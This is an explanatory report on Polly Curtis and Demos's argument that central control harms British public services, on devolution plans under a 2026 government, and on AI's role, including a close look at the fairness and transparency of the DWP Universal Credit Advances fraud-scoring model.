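# Polly Curtis and Demos on AI in British public services and the reform of the state

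## Who Polly Curtis and Demos are, and what they think is wrong with the British state

Polly Curtis is a British journalist and author who runs Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. She and her colleagues argue that British public services fail largely because ministers and officials in central government control them too tightly, and that citizens have lost trust in the state as a result. Curtis has also written about artificial intelligence, including in an essay for the Guardian. Her diagnosis of the state leads her to think that AI's effect on a public service depends on how the state around that service works.

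Curtis worked for many years at the Guardian, first as a reporter on education, health and social affairs and later as Whitehall editor, covering government. She then edited HuffPost UK, became a partner at Tortoise Media and managed PA Media, the national news agency, according to her speaker's profile, NHS ConfedExpo's *Polly Curtis*. In February 2022 Virago published her book *Behind Closed Doors*, an investigation of social services in England and why they break up families. It was a finalist for the Orwell Prize for political writing. Her predecessor at Demos, Polly Mackenzie, took up a new post in July 2022, according to University of the Arts London's *Polly Mackenzie*, so Curtis probably started around then. She was still chief executive in November 2026.

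Demos dates from 1993. It describes its mission as to "upgrade democracy in the UK" and lists public service reform as one of its four areas of work, according to Smart Thinking's *Demos*. In November 2023 it merged with Engage Britain, an organisation that brought members of the public into policy debates. Outside backers pay for at least some of its projects. Capita, a company that runs outsourced services for government, supported Demos' *The Social State Report*, published in 2021, before Curtis joined. *The Social State Report* argued for services built on relationships, an argument that does little to promote outsourcing.

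Demos publishes many writers, and not all of their papers state Curtis's views. Her author page in an Australian library of policy papers, APO's *Polly Curtis*, lists five papers she wrote or co-wrote, three of them on preventing social problems early. She also co-wrote *Citizens' White Paper* (2024), on involving citizens in policy, with Levin and two others. The fullest short statement of what Curtis and Demos think is wrong with the British state is a December 2024 magazine essay, Prospect's *Breaking central government's grip* (2024). Curtis almost certainly wrote it, because its writer speaks for Demos in the first person and her author page at the magazine, Prospect's *Polly Curtis*, lists exactly one article, filed under Government.

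### How the centre runs a service

"Whitehall", or "the centre", is shorthand for the ministries and central offices of the UK government. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have governments that run their own health services and schools, so most of what Demos writes on the subject concerns England. In England, the Treasury, the finance ministry, sets each department's spending limit in a periodic spending review. The department shares its money among hospitals, councils or job centres, with targets attached, such as a maximum wait for treatment. These local bodies report their figures to the department, and their managers answer for any shortfall. A hospital manager who sees that damp housing keeps making a patient ill cannot easily spend health money on the housing, because housing has a separate budget and different targets.

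Local bodies once had more freedom to act. At the turn of the twentieth century, 61 local authorities owned tram networks, according to *The revolution in progress*, an essay by the think tank Re:State. West Yorkshire began feasibility work on a tram system more than thirty years ago and still has no tram. Hambleton (2023), in *Why we must reverse forty years of super-centralisation*, dates the decline of local democracy to 1 August 1983, when Conservative ministers proposed to limit what councils could raise in local taxes. According to Prospect's *Can cities handle the money?* (2016), British cities kept under 10% of locally raised tax, compared with 35% in Germany and 50% in Canada.

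Demos is arguing with a government that already shares much of its language. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, promising the biggest changes in forty years, as Civil Service World's *New PM Andy Burnham pledges to 'put life's essentials back'* (2026) reported. Within a fortnight his cabinet had published a plan for "rewiring the state". Civil Service World's *Civil service 'must become smaller and more strategic', Burnham says* (2026) describes the plan as a new wave of devolution, the transfer of power and money from the centre to local areas. Dame Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service as Cabinet Secretary, used the same slogan for her annual lecture in November, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026).

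### The diagnosis

In her Prospect essay, Curtis criticises New Public Management, the approach of running public services with markets, managers and targets borrowed from business. She associates it with Tony Blair's governments. She argues against it by tracing a chain of causes, which she illustrates mostly with examples from people she has met.

When a department counts activities, such as treatments or assessments, staff have a reason to produce them and little room to ask what would help the person in front of them. Services become what Curtis calls "transactional tests, thresholds to pass and referral pathways", and people are sent from one to another. A friend of hers in a mental health crisis applied to a service for complex needs, which rejected her because her needs were too complex. A mother lost her children to care because she was too unstable to look after them, though no one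 had first offered her secure housing or any treatment beyond an online therapy course.

An unsolved problem returns as a crisis, often in a different and more expensive service. The council in Gateshead, for example, counted 3,300 contacts with one man over nine years. So demand grows, and users learn that they have to fight. Curtis describes patients who enter a "lottery" at eight in the morning for a doctor's appointment and then read a sign at reception warning them not to abuse the staff. The staff suffer too. Curtis borrows the term "moral injury" from the MP Kirsty McNeill to describe the harm people feel when their work makes them complicit in something they think wrong, and she notes that one in seven prison officers left the service in 2022. Having fewer staff makes the service worse, so the cycle repeats, and eventually people stop trusting the state.

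Her one broad statistic is that complaints to ombudsmen, the independent officials who investigate grievances against public bodies, have risen by a third since 2016. Curtis is well placed to know about complaints, because she has sat on the board of one ombudsman since 9 May 2022, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Non-executive Board member*. But the figure is weaker evidence than its prominence in the essay suggests. A rise of a third over eight years is under 4% a year. Curtis gives total complaints rather than complaints per user, so the total could rise because more people use the services or because more people know they can complain. Even if worse treatment explains the whole rise, the figure doesn't show whether targets or empty budgets caused it.

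Two years later she put more emphasis on how central government sets budgets. Demos' *The Milburn Review could be a blueprint* (2026), which Curtis wrote in November, is about the million or more young people in Britain who are not in education, employment or training. An interim report by Alan Milburn, who is reviewing the problem for the government, had found that the state spends around £25 on benefits for every £1 it spends on helping young people into work. Curtis attributes this to timing. The savings from prevention "arrive years later while the bills arrive now", so a department under pressure cuts prevention first. The ratio proves little, since it does not measure how much the next pound of help would save in benefits. But her explanation is plausible, and it would apply even without targets. The Chancellor evidently found it persuasive, because in October 2026 the government adopted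 a ring-fenced budget for prevention that Demos had proposed in 2023.

### Why the centre does not let go

Amy Gandon, a Demos fellow who worked in the Cabinet Office, tries to explain why no government has given up central control, despite the harm attributed to it. Over two years she interviewed more than a hundred civil servants and dozens of reformers outside Whitehall. In *The human handbrake* (Gandon, 2025), she finds that most officials respond rationally to an environment that punishes change, and she describes five features of that environment.

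Mistakes can become scandals, so officials protect themselves by adding layers of approval, running small pilots, and loading local leaders with reporting requirements even while promising devolution. Promotion favours "policy heroes", people who write well at speed and impress ministers, over people with the patience to see a reform through. Large organisations split into tribes, and staff in a policy team come to see councils and frontline workers as outsiders to manage. Whitehall also prefers standard programmes with neat rules. And ministers want results they can count before the next election, but it is hard to count the crises that prevention has averted.

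Gandon's best example is Troubled Families, a national programme that grew out of small local experiments in which workers built close relationships with families in difficulty. She argues that when the government scaled it up, numerical targets, payment by results and central monitoring displaced much of that work. If she is right, the first link in Curtis's chain forms again even when ministers set out to break it. That would be a problem for any reform that starts in Whitehall, including the ones Demos proposes.

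How far to believe this depends on whom Curtis interviewed. The Demos report, also called *The human handbrake*, draws on reformers ranging from permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, to council chief executives. People who have tried to change an institution know its obstacles well, but they also have a reason to blame it when their reforms fail. A study of reformers will also include little testimony from officials who stopped bad ideas. An earlier paper, Gandon's *Civil Unrest* (2023), raises the same concern because it relied on fifty current and former civil servants who volunteered their testimony. The interviews are good evidence that the five habits exist, but weaker evidence of how many reforms fail because of them rather than from lack of money.

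### What the trust figures can bear

The last link in the chain is trust, which surveys have tracked for years. *Trustwatch 2024* (Goss, Huband-Thompson and Curtis, 2024) combines published surveys with Demos's own polling and a panel. Its leading figure is that 45% of people "almost never" trust governments of any party to put the country before their party. Some 58% almost never trust politicians to tell the truth when in a tight corner, close to the 60% recorded after the 2009 parliamentary expenses scandal. In Demos's polling before the 2024 election campaign, 32% thought the UK was a well-functioning democracy.

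The 45% comes from British Social Attitudes, an annual survey by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which called it a record high in *Trust and confidence in Britain's system of government at record low* (2024). In 1986 the figure was 12%. Over the same period, the share who trust government always or most of the time fell from 40% to 14%, according to Seyd's *Is Britain Facing a Crisis of Political Trust?* (2024). *British Social Attitudes 43* (Curtice, Scholes and colleagues, 2026) explains that NatCen interviewed people face to face until 2019 and has since asked most of them to answer online. This change of method may explain part of the fall in trust, though hardly most of it.

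After the 2024 election, the share of people who trust government at least most of the time dropped again, to 12%, according to NatCen's *Britain's democracy*. The two-point drop may be noise, but the lack of a rise is more telling, because elections had usually lifted trust. The newest international data come from an online survey that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, ran in late 2025. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that, on average across 33 members, 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% have low or none. These averages have been roughly stable since 2023. Only eight countries have a trusting majority, and the UK is not one of them. The OECD and NatCen ask different questions, so the 40% and the 12% are not comparable, but together the surveys support *Trustwatch*'s claim that British trust is low.

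It is harder to tell whether bad services caused it. NatCen's researchers name dissatisfaction with the health service as one cause, alongside the economy and Brexit. But the OECD finds that trust in national government is only slightly associated with people's views of everyday services, and much more strongly with their views of how government takes big, complex decisions. *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (OECD, 2026) also finds that people who feel they have a say are much more likely to trust the government, but only 31% feel that they do. Everyday services do, however, matter a lot for trust in local government and the civil service.

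This fits *Trustwatch* better than the Prospect essay. Goss and colleagues argue that Starmer's government relied too narrowly on delivery and integrity to regain trust, and that people also object to how politics works. If so, improving services would restore only part of that trust. The two arguments are compatible, but a reader who takes the chain literally will expect more from public service reform than Demos's own trust research supports.

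### Control or money

In the Prospect essay, Curtis writes that "the underlying cause" of what went wrong is rising demand combined with years of austerity, the spending cuts that began in 2010. She puts the real-terms cut to council budgets since then at 20%. A few paragraphs later, she says that central control is in large part to blame for poor productivity. The two views are compatible, since the first is about how much money services have and the second is about what they achieve with it, but they point to different remedies.

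The two causes are hard to separate because they produce the same symptoms. A council that has lost a fifth of its money must turn people away, usually by raising the threshold for help and referring everyone else onward. Curtis blames targets for these same thresholds and referrals. Her own chronology also suggests that money was the cause, since New Labour's reforms raised expectations and trust collapsed "after a decade of austerity". Her best reply is that some of the rising demand comes from failure, because unsolved problems come back. That must be true to some degree, but the Gateshead case cannot show how much of the demand across the country arises this way.

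A better test would be a service whose budget grew while central control stayed in place. The health service comes closest, and its evidence is mixed. NatCen's *Who supports Reform?* notes that waiting times remain very high by historical standards despite a marked increase in health spending. That counts against the idea that money alone is the problem, although the pandemic backlog makes the comparison less clear. But Nuffield Trust's *Public satisfaction with the NHS and social care in 2025* reports that 26% of adults were satisfied with the health service in 2025, up six points in a year and the first rise since 2019. The improvement followed an extra £22.6 billion in the autumn 2024 budget, under ministers who still relied on the waiting-time targets that Curtis had warned against. This is one year's change from a very low base, but it is not what we would expect if her argument were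 right.

The think tank IPPR's account overlaps with both. In *The legitimacy trap*, IPPR argues that cuts make services worse, worse services feed anger and populism, and the political damage makes it harder to raise money for repairs. It also blames an overly centralised bureaucracy and especially outsourcing, which moved the knowledge of how to run services from the state to its contractors. If IPPR is right, a council could gain every freedom Demos wants but no longer have staff who know how to use it.

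Others doubt that central control is the problem. Prospect's *Be careful what you wish for when it comes to devolution* (2021) argues that progressives praise the councils they like and forget the many that tax and spend as little as they can and give vulnerable minorities only what the law requires. A rule from Whitehall may be the only protection people in those places have. Curtis's answer is to keep central goals but define them by results, such as longer lives, instead of by activities.

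A government that blamed the state's problems mainly on austerity would have to ask voters for more money, and they have become much less willing to give it. Curtice and colleagues found that in the autumn of 2025 only 36% of the public wanted higher taxes and more spending on health, education and benefits, down 19 points since 2022, while a record 19% wanted both reduced.

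## The reforms they propose and the part AI would play

Because voters are reluctant to pay more tax, a government that wants better services has to get more from the money it already spends. Demos proposes to do this by changing who decides how to spend it, and calls the result "liberated public services". The original proposal had little to do with AI, and Curtis's fullest account of it does not mention AI. Demos linked the proposal to AI most directly in November 2026, after a workshop with the government's technologists.

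### Freedom in return for results

Demos' *Liberated Public Services* proposes freeing four groups from New Public Management. Professionals would no longer work to tight specifications from the centre. Citizens could bring their "whole selves" to a service, so that someone with debts and depression would not have to go to a separate service for each. Communities could work alongside services, formally or informally. Ministers and civil servants would give up day-to-day management and have more time for strategy and for spreading good practice. Including this last group was shrewd, because it offers Whitehall something in return for the power it would lose.

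In her Prospect essay, Curtis turns this vision into a bargain she calls "earned liberation", in which public servants gain autonomy as they accept more responsibility for results. Combined authorities, in which neighbouring councils share powers, would write reform plans for their own areas. Whitehall would still set targets, but only for outcomes. Each area would get a single pot of money, so a hospital manager with a patient in a damp house could help pay for the repairs. Citizens' assemblies, made up of residents chosen by lot, would scrutinise new services. Curtis would begin with "Innovation Zones", where the more established combined authorities would try the whole package before the government decided whether to extend it.

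The outcome target is the weakest part of the bargain. Life expectancy moves slowly, and it depends on wages, smoking and who moves into an area as well as on public services. A mayor who took over those services today might wait ten years to learn whether the area had earned its freedom. Meanwhile, the Treasury would want figures each quarter, and the figures available that quickly tend to be counts of activity.

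The bargain should work better where results show sooner, as in youth employment, where officials can find out within months whether a young person has a job. Writing for Demos in November 2026, Curtis welcomed reports that Alan Milburn's final plan would give councils and mayors a central role in getting young people into work or training, and let them decide how to do it. Even so, Milburn expects the savings to take around a decade.

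That delay is the reason for the ring-fenced prevention budget, formally the Preventative Departmental Expenditure Limit. Departments already have separate limits for day-to-day and capital spending, which make it harder to spend the building budget on wages. The new limit would protect money for prevention in the same way. It takes effect at the 2027 Spending Review. The Treasury will have to decide what counts as prevention, and every department will have a reason to relabel its existing work as prevention. The limit would also stop managers from moving money, which the single local pot encourages them to do. Demos could reply that the limit should bind Whitehall and leave local areas free, but the government would have to write the rules that way.

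### One man in Gateshead

Curtis's main evidence that giving staff freedom works comes from Gateshead, in the north-east of England. The council there spent £2m over nine years on the man whose 3,300 interactions with services it had counted, roughly one a day. Staff had referred him through all the approved services and none had helped. The council then gave him a team of its most experienced key workers and let them try whatever seemed sensible. They found him secure housing, a treatment plan that suited him and ways to make social connections. Curtis writes that carpentry lessons or a dentist helped other people.

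*Putting relationships first* summarises the principles of this "liberated method" from an essay by Mark Smith, who helped to develop it. Frontline staff have the authority to make decisions. They ask people how they can help and try to find out what a good life would look like for them, without doing assessments or making referrals. In *Freeing up the front-line by liberating the method*, Smith describes a mother, Juliet, whose children social services were talking about removing. A member of staff named Jim learned that she had a chance of more working hours, and more money, if she could move house. He rang Smith, and together with the housing department they made the move possible, which took permission to act on what Jim had heard but no new programme.

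The method is expensive per person. Ron Charlton of Gateshead Council told the podcast On a Human Basis that it requires low case numbers because the work takes so much time and emotional effort. The expense hardly matters for the man in Curtis's example, who cost about £222,000 a year, enough to pay for four full-time workers at £55,000 each. Someone who costs the state £5,000 a year cannot have a team like that, and most people who use public services are much closer to the second case. Gateshead therefore supports the claim that freedom saves money on a small group of people in severe difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about schools or routine surgery.

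A council that paid for key workers would save money mostly for the police, probation and the health service, judging by slides from Changing Futures, the programme through which Smith worked. The slides appear in *Why doesn't learning stick* (2026) by MEAM, a coalition of charities concerned with people who have several severe problems at once. They put the costs of three people at about £1.9m, £1.6m and £440,000, and count 1,571 interactions with criminal justice, 1,474 with health services and 398 with safeguarding and social care. Nearly nine in ten of these interactions fall outside social care. This mismatch between who pays and who saves seems to me the best argument for a single local pot, and Curtis could make more of it.

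The results look encouraging. The slides also track alcohol-related hospital admissions person by person, and nine of the people listed had 152 admissions between them in 2022 and 34 in 2024. But programmes like this tend to find people at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. The fall was also uneven, as four of the nine had their highest number of admissions in 2023. *The ‘liberated method’* (Smith, Hesselgreaves and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach in an academic journal, but Smith and Charlton both co-wrote it, so it is not an independent test.

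### What AI could have done for him

If Gateshead had had today's AI throughout those nine years and had otherwise carried on as before, software could have drafted each referral, summarised the man's file for the next service and booked the appointment. If this had cut the cost of every interaction by a fifth, the council would have saved £400,000 but still spent £1.6m sending him to services that did not give him a secure home. Staff might even have made more referrals, since each one would have taken less effort.

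The key workers could have used the same software better. It could have assembled nine years of scattered records into one timeline, so he did not have to repeat his story to every new person. It could have searched housing rules for an exception that applied to him, or written up notes after a visit. Perhaps most usefully, it could have shown in the first year that one man was turning up every day, when each service had records of only its own share of his visits.

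Each of these uses carries a risk. Police and health records contain mistakes, and a neat summary makes them look like established facts. A tool that finds people with many contacts could easily become one that scores them, with the dangers of automated decisions. If software saves a key worker five hours a week, a manager under pressure will be tempted to add another case, though Charlton says the method depends on keeping caseloads low.

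### A different job for Whitehall

If local areas run services, the centre needs another role, which Aidan Garner and Jess Sargeant describe in Demos' *Northcote-Trevelyan 2.0* (October 2026). The title refers to the 1854 report by Northcote and Trevelyan that founded Britain's permanent, impartial civil service. Gladstone, then Chancellor, had commissioned it because government jobs went to people with connections. They recommended recruitment by examination, promotion on merit and a uniform system of entry, as Romeo recounted in her November lecture. Garner and Sargeant want a "Burnham-Romeo plan" of similar ambition, named after the prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary.

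Their plan consists of six shifts. Among them, Whitehall would lead instead of manage, and replace fiscal control with local autonomy. Services would answer to citizens instead of the centre. Central government would stop treating councils as a delivery vehicle and build their capacity. Garner and Sargeant call the result an "enabling centre", which sets direction and national standards and lets local leaders decide how to meet them. They want it to treat citizens as partners in government, not just customers.

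A second Northcote-Trevelyan would have to undo some of what the first did. According to Romeo, the uniform entry system established the civil service generalist, an official who can move between any two subjects. Gandon's complaint about "policy heroes" is partly about such officials.

Changing whom services answer to will probably be the hardest of these shifts. Romeo reminded her audience of the Carltona principle, from a 1943 court case, under which the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own. Job centre staff are civil servants, so a bad decision in a job centre is legally the decision of a minister in London. A minister who has to answer for such decisions will want some control over them. Devolution can break that link only if a local leader takes the blame instead and voters know who that leader is.

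Romeo gave the lecture on 10 November at the London School of Economics, with the prime minister in the audience. She said that the future civil service must look very different from today's but keep its values. As an example of its old habits, she described her second day at work, when the facilities team realised they had overestimated her grade and swapped her six chairs with arms for four without arms.

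Sargeant attended the lecture and responded the next day in Demos' *Cabinet Secretary’s lecture on the future civil service* (2026). She thought Romeo had picked the right issues, including the use of AI "to make public services more human", but would need to go beyond the solutions she offered. Sargeant wanted a clearer answer to what the future civil service is for, and wanted the service to involve citizens in making policy. Her comment is only a few sentences long and does not name a measure that Romeo should have announced. The Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* similarly calls for urgent reform.

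Dunton (2026), in *Moves between central government and wider public sector ‘will become the norm’*, reported in August that Romeo expects civil servants to move routinely between departments and the wider public sector. This is one of her less noticed ideas, but it might achieve more than either critic allows. Gandon found that policy staff come to see councils as outsiders, and that view is harder to hold after working in a council.

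### Digital devolution

Two days after the lecture, Joe Martin and Sargeant published Demos' *Digital Devolution* (2026), which brings AI into the plan. It draws on a full-day workshop that Demos held with the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central body for government's digital work. Their starting point is that the government is moving power out of Whitehall while the public sector is rapidly adopting AI. They explore how narratives, meaning shared accounts of what a reform is for, could drive both changes.

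Demos had been working towards this for some time. In *The respect story*, an earlier paper for Demos, Tom Webb argued that most reformers now agree on preventative and relational services, and that reform is stalling because it lacks a story. A story has practical effects because it influences what people measure. A department that presents AI as a way to save money will count the posts it has cut. If it presents AI as a way to give staff more time with people, someone will eventually ask how much time staff gained.

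Still, Gandon's interviews suggest that a better story can only do so much, because the officials she met were responding to promotion rules, budgets and the fear of scandal, which a story does not change. The guest list is also a little odd. Demos says that participants came from the civil service, think tanks, and the digital and AI sectors, but does not mention frontline staff or the people who use services, whom its own reforms are meant to put first.

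The workshop may still have practical consequences, because GDS is writing the plan for digital and data devolution. In *Supporting devolution through digital, data and AI* (2026), GDS promises a two-year strategy and roadmap as part of a forthcoming white paper. It also offers to share expertise with the new regional authorities and to tackle barriers that no single organisation can remove.

How GDS does this could determine how much freedom local areas have in practice. Every council might adopt the same AI case-management system, built to a specification from London. If that system required an assessment before opening a case, councils could not follow Smith's rule against assessments, whatever the white paper's policy on local autonomy. A Gateshead team would need to be able to change the software, or at least leave the assessment field blank.

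Freeguard and Tennison (2026), in *A digital, devolved state needs to be deliberate*, add that the current debate is about moving power between the state and its citizens as well as between levels of government. A mayor who buys an AI system that residents cannot question has moved power geographically closer to them without giving them more say over how it is used.

### Whether AI gives staff more time for people

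The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, offers the main rival programme. In 2024 it estimated that AI could save the public sector up to £40bn a year. This was a forecast rather than a measurement of savings achieved, and it is now out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones it was based on.

The institute and Demos both think the present way of running services cannot cope with demand, and both want AI to take routine paperwork away from staff. But the institute starts from the technology and wants a strong centre to push it through, with shared data and a digital identity for every citizen, while Demos starts from who holds power. In the Gateshead case, the institute's approach shows the most promise for reducing the average cost of an interaction (£606), and Demos's for reducing the number of interactions (3,300). A government could work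 on both, but if it can only manage one at first, the Gateshead case suggests starting with the number of interactions.

Both programmes also rely on the claim that time saved on paperwork becomes time spent with people, but the British evidence for that is thin. In a government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same tool and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

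In a more relevant trial, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, AI wrote up clinicians' notes while they talked to patients. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting with patients directly, and staff in emergency departments saw about 13% more patients per shift. Managers choose how to divide the gain between time with patients and the number of patients seen, and a manager with a waiting-time target will choose to see more patients. This is the strongest support I know of for Curtis's view that what AI does for a service depends on how the state runs it.

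Today's models are much better than those in the trials, so the time savings are probably larger now. How managers will use that time is still unclear. In a poll by Re:State and the consultancy Deloitte, 51% feared that AI would mean less human contact. They could be wrong, but the closure of bank branches gives them some reason to worry.

### Objections to letting go

Devolution may make services more unequal. *Mayoral Strategic Authorities*, an article in Political Quarterly, argues that Labour's plans risk entrenching inequality between places. Demos replies that central government would keep setting national standards. That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves open how detailed the standards should be. A standard such as "Everyone should have a safe home" leaves a council free to do very little, and one precise enough to prevent that would start to resemble the targets Demos wants to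 remove.

Many councils may also lack the skills to use their freedom, especially with AI. Future Governance Forum's *Local government for the digital era* describes a fragmented local digital landscape in which councils risk falling further behind central government in service quality. Demos proposes building local capacity, and Curtis writes that funding and powers must follow any new responsibilities. Her Innovation Zones would also address the problem by starting with the places most likely to cope. But those places would then get the money and practice first, while the weakest councils waited. A trial in the strongest areas would also provide little evidence of how the reform would work elsewhere.

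Trials have another weakness, which Greater Manchester has already encountered. Its Live Well programme tries to organise help around people's whole lives instead of sending them from one scheme to the next. According to an article for the Institute for Government, without deeper changes to the state, such work stays partial and can look like an add-on. This resembles Gandon's account of Troubled Families and suggests that an Innovation Zone needs its single budget from the first day, or the government will be testing whether services cooperate out of goodwill.

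Finally, dozens of areas could each pay for their own version of the same system. The Future Governance Forum already finds unnecessary duplication, and blames a "missing middle" between councils and central government. Its paper *Time for a local government digital revolution* calls for a new body to bring councils together around shared problems, with regional centres to develop ideas for different areas. Demos's partnership with GDS suggests a similar compromise, in which central government helps with the common foundations and local areas decide what to build on them. That division is easy to draw for ordinary components such as payments or secure sign-in, but harder for an AI system that advises a key worker, because the advice reflects somebody's view of what good help looks like. Under Demos's plan, that view should come from the key worker and the person they are helping.

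## The risks of automating decisions about citizens

A key worker in Gateshead can ask people what would help them, but most people who claim a benefit have to explain themselves on a form, which software may score before any official reads it. If the score largely determines the outcome, the decision is automated in practice, even when an official signs it off.

This discussion tests Curtis's wider argument and does not report her views on automated decisions. If services have become a series of thresholds, as she complains, software will tend to add another that claimants cannot see. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a good test case because it runs benefits centrally and has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud since about 2022.

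### One claim, from form to appeal

Suppose a woman of 58 loses her job and claims Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. She cannot pay her bills until the first payment arrives, so she asks for an advance, which she will have to repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8bn. It has a model that uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent, according to the model's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. If the probability is low and no other check flags her request, she will usually get the money the same day. If it is high, an official reviews the request before DWP pays.

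Mistakes can enter before the model scores anyone. DWP trained it on the outcomes of earlier requests, so if officials used to refuse honest people of a certain kind too often, the model will have learned to flag people like them. Officials do sometimes penalise people without enough evidence. DWP has cancelled almost 200 fraud penalties from 2023 to 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). The computers that hold the records can be a problem too. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found outdated and insecure systems across the public sector.

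The score may be wrong more often for some groups than for others. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It measures how often the model refers a group to an official and how often the official then refuses the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that the two groups fared the same.

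| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The woman of 58 is in an age group that the model refers much more often than people aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those referrals are mistaken. Per applicant, the model therefore wrongly refers people aged 55 to 65 at least 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. Applicants over 65 had a far higher rate still, but they made up only 0.1% of cases.

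The result for foreign nationals is harder to judge. The model is fair by one standard, since an official who receives a referral has about as much reason to suspect a foreigner as a Briton. But it is unfair by another reasonable standard, since an honest foreign applicant is more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest British one. DWP wants its two measures to move together, and says it is unknown whether an effective model could make them identical at all times.

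DWP does not give the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, but its other figures give a rough upper limit. It estimates fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60m, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. The model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random sampling does. If fraud is about as common by number as by value, at most 22% of flagged requests are fraudulent, and most of the people the model flags are honest.

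Much then depends on the official. Someone who sees a high score has a reason to follow it, since a manager is more likely to blame her for paying a fraudster than for refusing an honest applicant. DWP sensibly guards against this by not showing reviewers the score or telling them that the model flagged the case, and by mixing in some requests that the model scored as low-risk. That should reduce deference a lot, though reviewers still know that cases reach them for a reason.

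The same defence makes it harder to give the woman an explanation. The official can say why she refused the advance, but not why the model picked out the request, because she does not know that it did. Outsiders cannot easily work it out either. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP has withheld 17 fields of the model's public record on the grounds that the details could help fraudsters. This is a good reason to hide which characteristics raise a score, but a weaker reason to hide how much data DWP used.

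She can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, or ask for another advance. But an advance only covers the wait for the first payment, so an appeal that takes longer than that wait is decided too late to help. If the official checks her request and approves it, she has no refusal to appeal against. Appeals can therefore correct wrong refusals but not wrong suspicion, which is where DWP measured the inequality. When nobody challenges a wrong refusal, DWP counts it as a correct referral and may train the next version of the model on it.

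### What the model has achieved

So far the harm to each honest person looks small. The median delay for someone whom the model flags and an official then approves is one day. But the benefit is small too. Sir Peter Schofield, permanent secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5m over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. That is about £700 per rejection. Schofield credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. When journalists asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, DWP did not clarify, according to Trendall. Since the model saves at most about £1.6m a year, it is worth keeping only if it is cheap to run and does almost no harm.

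DWP concluded in 2025 that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but admitted that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it. In July, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, about the model's effectiveness. The figures in the table predate these steps, so they may not describe the model DWP uses now.

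In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model and took no further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP shared classified information which satisfied the watchdog that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But a model that is not given an applicant's nationality can still flag foreigners more often if it relies on something that tends to go with being foreign, such as a recent arrival at an address. The watchdog was also concerned with Europeans who have rights under the Brexit agreements, whereas DWP's figure of 2.27 covers all foreign nationals. Both findings may be right, but the public cannot check the watchdog's because it relies on classified information.

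The minister Lilian Greenwood told Parliament in October that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This can be literally true, since a check on an advance is not a fraud investigation, but someone who read only her answer might not learn that the Advances model exists. The MP who asked the question also requested results by protected characteristic (traits such as age, sex and race that equality law covers), but Greenwood did not provide them.

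The next use of AI could matter more, because a mistake could put at risk the regular income of people who already live on Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November DWP was testing a model to choose which claims to review, with staff still making the decisions. But the reviews can also find that someone is getting too little, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. A model that looked for underpaid people would be one of the better uses of AI in the benefits system.

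### What the law requires

UK law gives the woman of 58 some protection, but much of it depends on information she does not have. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that lawyers distinguish decisions that software makes alone from those with a "human in the loop". DWP puts the Advances model in the second group and says it involves no automated decision-making, so any right that applied only to decisions made by software alone would not help her.

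The Public Law Project, a legal charity, wants to help citizens use their rights under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the newest relevant law. Its researcher Caroline Selman told Trendall that people cannot exercise those rights unless they know when software has played a part in a decision about them. She also thinks the law has to change further, because it developed with human decision-makers in mind.

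Like all public bodies, DWP must also have due regard to equality, but it is hard to see how it can do this properly with the data it has. The Equality Act lists nine protected characteristics, but DWP could test the model only for age. It asks claimants about the others, but too few of the people the model flagged had answered. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP therefore has little evidence to support its "minimal concern", though the missing data do not prove that the model discriminates by race or sex.

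The requirement to be open about such software has even less legal force. Government guidance requires departments to publish a record of the algorithms they use, but no statute does. Departments can withhold details under the same exemptions that apply to freedom of information requests. Someone who disputes an exemption in a freedom of information case can complain and have the law enforced, but Selman points out that no such route exists for the algorithm records.

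In *Automated public decision making and the need for regulation*, the law professor Andrew Murray (2024) argues that the state needs its own rules for automated decisions because only the state can compel people to use its services and be bound by its decisions. A customer who dislikes how a bank uses AI can move to another bank, but the woman of 58 cannot take her claim to another benefits department.

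### How claimants and citizens see it

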